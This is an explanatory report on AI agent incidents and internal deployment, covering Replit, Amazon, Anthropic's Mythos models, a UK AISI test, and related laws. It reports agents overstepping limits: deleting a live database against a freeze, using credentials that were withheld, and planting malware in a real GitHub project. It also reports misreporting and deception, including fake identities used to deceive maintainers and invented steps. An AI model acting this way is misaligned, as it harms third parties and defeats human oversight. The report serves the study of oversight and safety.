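Anthropic used these results to promote auto mode, but they are weak evidence of how well the classifier works. Almost no attacks succeeded against Claude even without it, so the low success rate is mostly due to the models. Far more attacks succeeded against OpenAI's models without a reviewer, and adding OpenAI's reviewer cut that number by about two-thirds. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the figures, and the test left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions.

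### Replit: a limit on what the agent can reach

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with Replit's coding agent when the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. After the deletion, the agent wrongly told him that the data could not be recovered.

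A month earlier, Feng and colleagues had classified Replit's agent at level 3, where the agent is supposed to consult the user. But Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction to the model, and nothing in the software enforced it.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate the development database from the live one. He also promised a mode that lets users plan with the agent without it changing the code. The separation was a good response because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions or the user paying attention.

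In September 2025, Replit launched Agent 3, which it advertised as able to work unattended for up to 200 minutes, so the company had not become more cautious about autonomy in general. This can be consistent with restricting access to live data, because a long unattended session is much less dangerous if the agent can't reach that data.

### Amazon: a disputed rule about senior approval

Amazon's case is harder to interpret because the company disputes much of what newspapers reported. The Financial Times linked a December 2025 disruption to part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, to Amazon's coding agent, Kiro. A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent fix a problem without intervening. According to GeekWire, Amazon attributed the disruption to a "misconfigured role" and said the same mistake could have happened with any tool.

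Amazon may be right about the cause, but scoped permissions should prevent a role from granting too much access. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems. The Stack noted that the company didn't specify who counted as a peer or whether the rule covered access by agents.

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, including one in which customers couldn't check out or see prices for about six hours. The Financial Times obtained internal documents that linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes, among other factors. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* recounts the newspaper's report that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes.

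Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It said only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said the Financial Times had corrected some of its original claims.

Other documents suggest that Amazon did tighten its controls on changes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the site's infrastructure, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. An early draft of one document named AI-assisted changes as a factor, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that the measures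 covered about 335 systems.

These accounts may be compatible. If the reset applied to every change on those systems, whether a person or an AI wrote it, Amazon could truthfully say that it had no new approval rule for engineers using AI. If Amazon's description of the incident is accurate, senior sign-off on AI-written code wouldn't have prevented it, because a person believed the advice and acted on it.

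The reset was meant to last 90 days from mid-March, so it would have ended in mid-June. It isn't clear what replaced it. At the end of June, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reported that Amazon's top security engineer thought human review failed when it became repetitive. That would apply to senior engineers approving a long queue of AI-assisted changes as much as to a developer clicking through prompts.

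Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that by November Amazon had revised its guidelines for software engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI the engineers use. This could remove one reason to use AI carelessly. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *‘Proceed with caution’* that such use was worrying experts in March. Lukasz Olejnik, a security consultant, told Rogelberg that he wasn't against deploying AI, only against "using AI for the sake of using AI". But Amazon hasn't slowed down everywhere, as Bishop also describes an AWS team that took a new AI model from concept to public release in less than a week.

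## Models kept inside the laboratory or with official testers

Developers also run agents on their own systems, usually with newer models than customers have. Internal deployment keeps outsiders away from a model, but staff and their agents may use it on company data or on the code that trains the next model. The safeguards may also be weaker, which Anthropic's older scaling policy allowed for internal use.

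Official testers also often get a model before the public does, with safeguards switched off so that they can measure everything it can do. In July 2026, one such test in Britain led Claude Mythos 5 to attack a real software project.

### The review before staff used Mythos Preview

Anthropic used to let its staff start using a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. For Claude Mythos Preview it added a 24-hour review, because the model's abilities had grown so much. During the review, only a small group could use the model, and staff couldn't yet run it in tools such as Claude Code. Anthropic wanted to check that the model wouldn't damage the company's systems or act against the company from inside.

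Specialists in alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and security ran about a dozen sets of tests at once. They found no sign that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own. It refused to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys, even under pressure. It sometimes made up steps it hadn't carried out. Research leaders approved the model, and staff began using an early version on 24 February.

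The worst problems appeared afterwards, in internal use, where Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it stopped similar evaluations for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. The model also published an internal user's code-related material on a public page against that user's wishes. In several cases it obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. The company admitted that it hadn't known how risky these versions were when it first gave them to staff.

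Anthropic gave several reasons why the review missed this. Severe failures were rare and tended to occur in long sessions, which automated tests don't reproduce well. A small group of testers couldn't match the variety of work that the whole staff would give the model, and the one-day limit encouraged them to look for blatant failures. Suppose, for illustration, that the model does something severe once in 100,000 tasks. The failure has about an 18% chance of appearing at least once in a review of 20,000 tasks, but staff who then give the model a million tasks should expect it about ten times.

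Anthropic still thought the review was worthwhile and said it would repeat it for future models, with rehearsals on earlier versions and more tests inside the tools staff actually use. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the security think tank IST, calls the review an important detail that others had overlooked. A short review can catch a plainly dangerous model, but staff working on real systems were in effect the test group for rarer failures.

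Mythos Preview behaved better than Claude Opus 4.6 on most of Anthropic's tests. Anthropic still thought it probably posed a greater risk, because staff trusted it with harder tasks and watched it less closely, and because its rare mistakes could do more damage.

Outsiders had little chance to question any of this at the time. Anthropic's scaling policy requires risk reports to cover an internal model only if the company judges that the model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. Staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when Anthropic published its assessment of the model on 7 April.

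### Stronger models that may never go on sale

By August, Anthropic was using another model that it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used this "Model 2" and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. Anthropic described Model 2 as a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks, though a smaller jump than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. It said it routinely trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to sell.

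Three months later the gap seemed much larger. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be safely released. They also said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

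Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The companies could then sell products for business, science or mathematics without giving customers the strongest model. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first or no longer understood how serious the risks were.

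An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training and extends to its own use of models. Anthropic also said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had downsides, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

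Most of the report rests on anonymous sources, and outsiders can't test the models. But neither company's published response disputed the central claim, and some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years. Mills also notes that unreleased models broke into Hugging Face.

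Anthropic's reply is a good argument against treating internal deployment as the safe option. Six days after the report, the company paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause protects the public from misuse of those models, but it doesn't by itself limit what staff and agents do with them inside the company. It may even lead the company to rely more on internal use, because a model that earns nothing from customers can still speed up research.

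### The July test in Britain

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what new models could do for an attacker. In late July 2026, it gave seven models a hacking challenge in which an agent had to find protected data on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the challenge 122 times on two such networks, including 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

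AISI had given the agents broad permissions. It left internet access on so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had the developers' cybersecurity classifiers switched off. It didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of them.

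In the most serious run, the task instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended way to get the data. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then found that a machine in the simulation was contacting GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and concluded that it could plant malware in a project there for the machine to download. The project it chose belonged to real developers who were not involved in the test.

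Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describe what followed.

- Mythos 5 opened a GitHub account, proposed a code change with malware hidden in it, and emailed the maintainers while posing as a human user.
- An outside developer ran the model's code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers that it was malicious.
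- Mythos 5 used a second fake identity to vouch for the change by email and in public comments. The Record reports that it timed its endorsements to look like independent feedback.
- When a reviewer raised the problem, it called the malware an honest mistake, appeared to remove it, and tried to add it again.
- A maintainer refused the change. The model was still pressing for approval when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

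Mythos 5 also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. In other runs it published a fake payment page to spread malware and tried to log in to a real developer's GitHub account.

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. The behaviour had begun on 25 July, and nobody had been watching the agents as they worked. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs.

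AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that harm had sometimes been only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it had depended on alert people instead of a technical barrier. It also accepted that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. The faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

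### Replaying the attack

Anthropic and AISI each investigated by restarting the main run from various points, without real internet access, and changing the information the model had. They published their results on 23 October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) details AISI's investigation. AISI's researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary the model used to track its work. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the test.

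| Replay of Mythos 5 | Change to its information | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early in the run | None | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Anthropic, early in the run | Its own reasoning now noted possible harm to real people | Began the attack in 13% |
| Anthropic, middle or late in the attack | None | Stopped by itself in 2% |
| Anthropic, middle or late in the attack | Evidence that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |
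| AISI, about to submit the malware | 16 edits about the maintainer and the live internet | Continued in every observed sample |
| AISI, about to submit the malware | The same edits and a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" | Continued in 3 of 25 |

The two teams intervened at different points, which may explain why the 13% seems to conflict with AISI's results. Anthropic made its edit before the attack began, while AISI intervened when the model was about to submit the malware. Both results fit Anthropic's suggestion that the model builds up "momentum". If that is right, a warning is much more effective at the start of a task than halfway through.

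AISI also asked Mythos 5 directly about the attack. After about four edits, the model usually answered that continuing would harm real people and was outside the test's scope, but it attacked just as often. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) notes that researchers asked these questions separately from the runs in which the model continued its task. The model therefore didn't give the right answer and then attack in the same run. The result still shows that asking a model about a situation is a poor way to predict what it will do there.

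Järviniemi and colleagues think the pattern could be "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, as one would expect from motivated reasoning but not from random mistakes. However, AISI couldn't tell whether the reasoning caused the attack or was only an excuse for it.

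Six of the seven models in this comparison, including GPT-5.6 Sol, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between their answers and their actions depended partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three Anthropic models.

In Anthropic's replays, newer models such as Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 attacked at most 13% of the time, less often than older models. Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed. AISI replied that newer Anthropic models also mention more often that someone may be testing them. The models may behave better in general, or only when they suspect a test. The replays so far can't show which, and a developer would need to know before deciding whether to give one of these models more freedom.

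### What changed afterwards

In August, AISI said it would no longer allow internet access by default and that staff would have to justify it each time. It promised finer controls on what agents can reach, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It has since committed to running this type of test without internet access until stronger controls are in place. METR is to review the incident independently.

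Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had never seen such social engineering of real people in an earlier incident or internal test. It also said that Fable 5's safeguards would have flagged the behaviour immediately if they had been on. That matters for the public model, but official testers switch the safeguards off on purpose and so cannot rely on them.

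Similar cases had already emerged that summer. OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that models under test had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and Fortune (2026) reports that both paused some evaluations while they added protections. Anthropic traced four incidents to tests built by one outside partner. Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but somebody had connected it to the internet by mistake. AISI provided internet access deliberately, so a misconfigured network can't explain the British case.

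### A trusted user doesn't limit the model

As a government body with security staff and a legitimate purpose, AISI is about as trustworthy a user as a developer could find, and it would pass any check of identity or intent. Its trustworthiness did not restrain Mythos 5, because vetting users limits what they ask a model to do but doesn't affect how the model does it.

Some customers work under conditions fairly similar to those in AISI's test, although AISI stressed that the configuration it tested wasn't commercially available. Glasswing's partners had Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity blocks, and a professional tester's agent often needs a network connection. The higher access tiers therefore need limits on the agent as well as on the customer.

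Limiting what the agent could reach would have worked best in July. The explicit instruction not to attack stopped the model in 22 of 25 replays, while a machine with no connection to GitHub would have kept every run away from the project. AISI notes that such instructions normally appear in the prompt, where a model might follow them more reliably. AISI (2026) likewise concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

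Agents without internet access can't download tools, so the test may underestimate what a real attacker could do with the same model. Allowing only approved websites partly solves this problem, but agents can use GitHub to contact strangers as well as to get tools, so AISI would have to let them download from it without letting them post.

The same applies inside a company. Employees are vetted, have contracts and mostly want the company to succeed, but the incidents with Mythos Preview began with ordinary requests from people like them.

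### Secrecy against exposure

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), Apollo Research argued against relying on internal deployment. It expected companies to use their most capable systems internally first, with little outside knowledge or oversight. If those systems did much of a company's AI research, progress could accelerate out of public view, and a model with unwanted goals could influence its successors before anyone outside knew it existed. Even if the models behaved perfectly, a small group could gain a great deal of power through abilities that nobody else had.

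Stix and her co-authors recommend that companies set rules for who and what may use an internal system, create bodies to oversee that use, and share certain information with governments, but they don't propose publishing every model. They also want companies and governments to plan together for emergencies.

Later cases support this concern about outside checks. ChatGPT's users complained about the flattering GPT-4o update as soon as they got it, and researchers at Amazon found the hole in Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch. In AISI's test, an outside developer recognised the malware and a maintainer refused it. Far fewer people can notice an internal model's faults, and most of them work for the company that wants to use it.

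General release would be a very dangerous way to get outside review of a model that its own developer can't control. More people would examine the model, but criminals would be among them, and everyone else would be exposed to its mistakes. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview generally in April, outsiders might have found its reckless behavior sooner, while attackers used it to build exploits.

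This reply is a convincing argument against general release, but it doesn't justify secrecy. A company can keep a model in-house and still let outside inspectors examine it, give a regulator its incident records, and tell the public that the model exists. The inspectors would need strict limits on what the model can reach, as the July test showed.

### Legal duties on internal use

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and covers internal use of models. Its main duties apply to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around human oversight. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,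 or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

These developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, so officials may learn about a model like Model 2 while the public doesn't. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers, which matters more for internal models because employees may be the only people who know about them.

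Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, but it includes loss of control that injures someone and cases where a model deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An attack like the one in July would probably not qualify, because Mythos 5 deceived a software maintainer rather than its developer, and nobody was hurt.

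The EU's AI Act applies mainly once a company puts a model on the market. Its recitals guide how the law is interpreted, and one of them excludes models used for purely internal processes, provided that those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It isn't clear how this exclusion applies to an internal model that writes the code or generates the training data for a public one.

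The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further, but signing it is voluntary. Signatories agree to assess and reduce the most serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to protect the weights against insiders, including the models themselves. They must send the EU's AI Office a full safety report when they put a model on the market, so they may never have to submit one for a model they keep in-house.

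Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, but developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of the 15 days California allows.

None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before its staff start using a new model, or to hold a review like Anthropic's for Mythos Preview, and none sets how long such a review should last. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they review their risk assessments and safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. A developer that promised a day-long review would have to carry it out, but it could also promise less.
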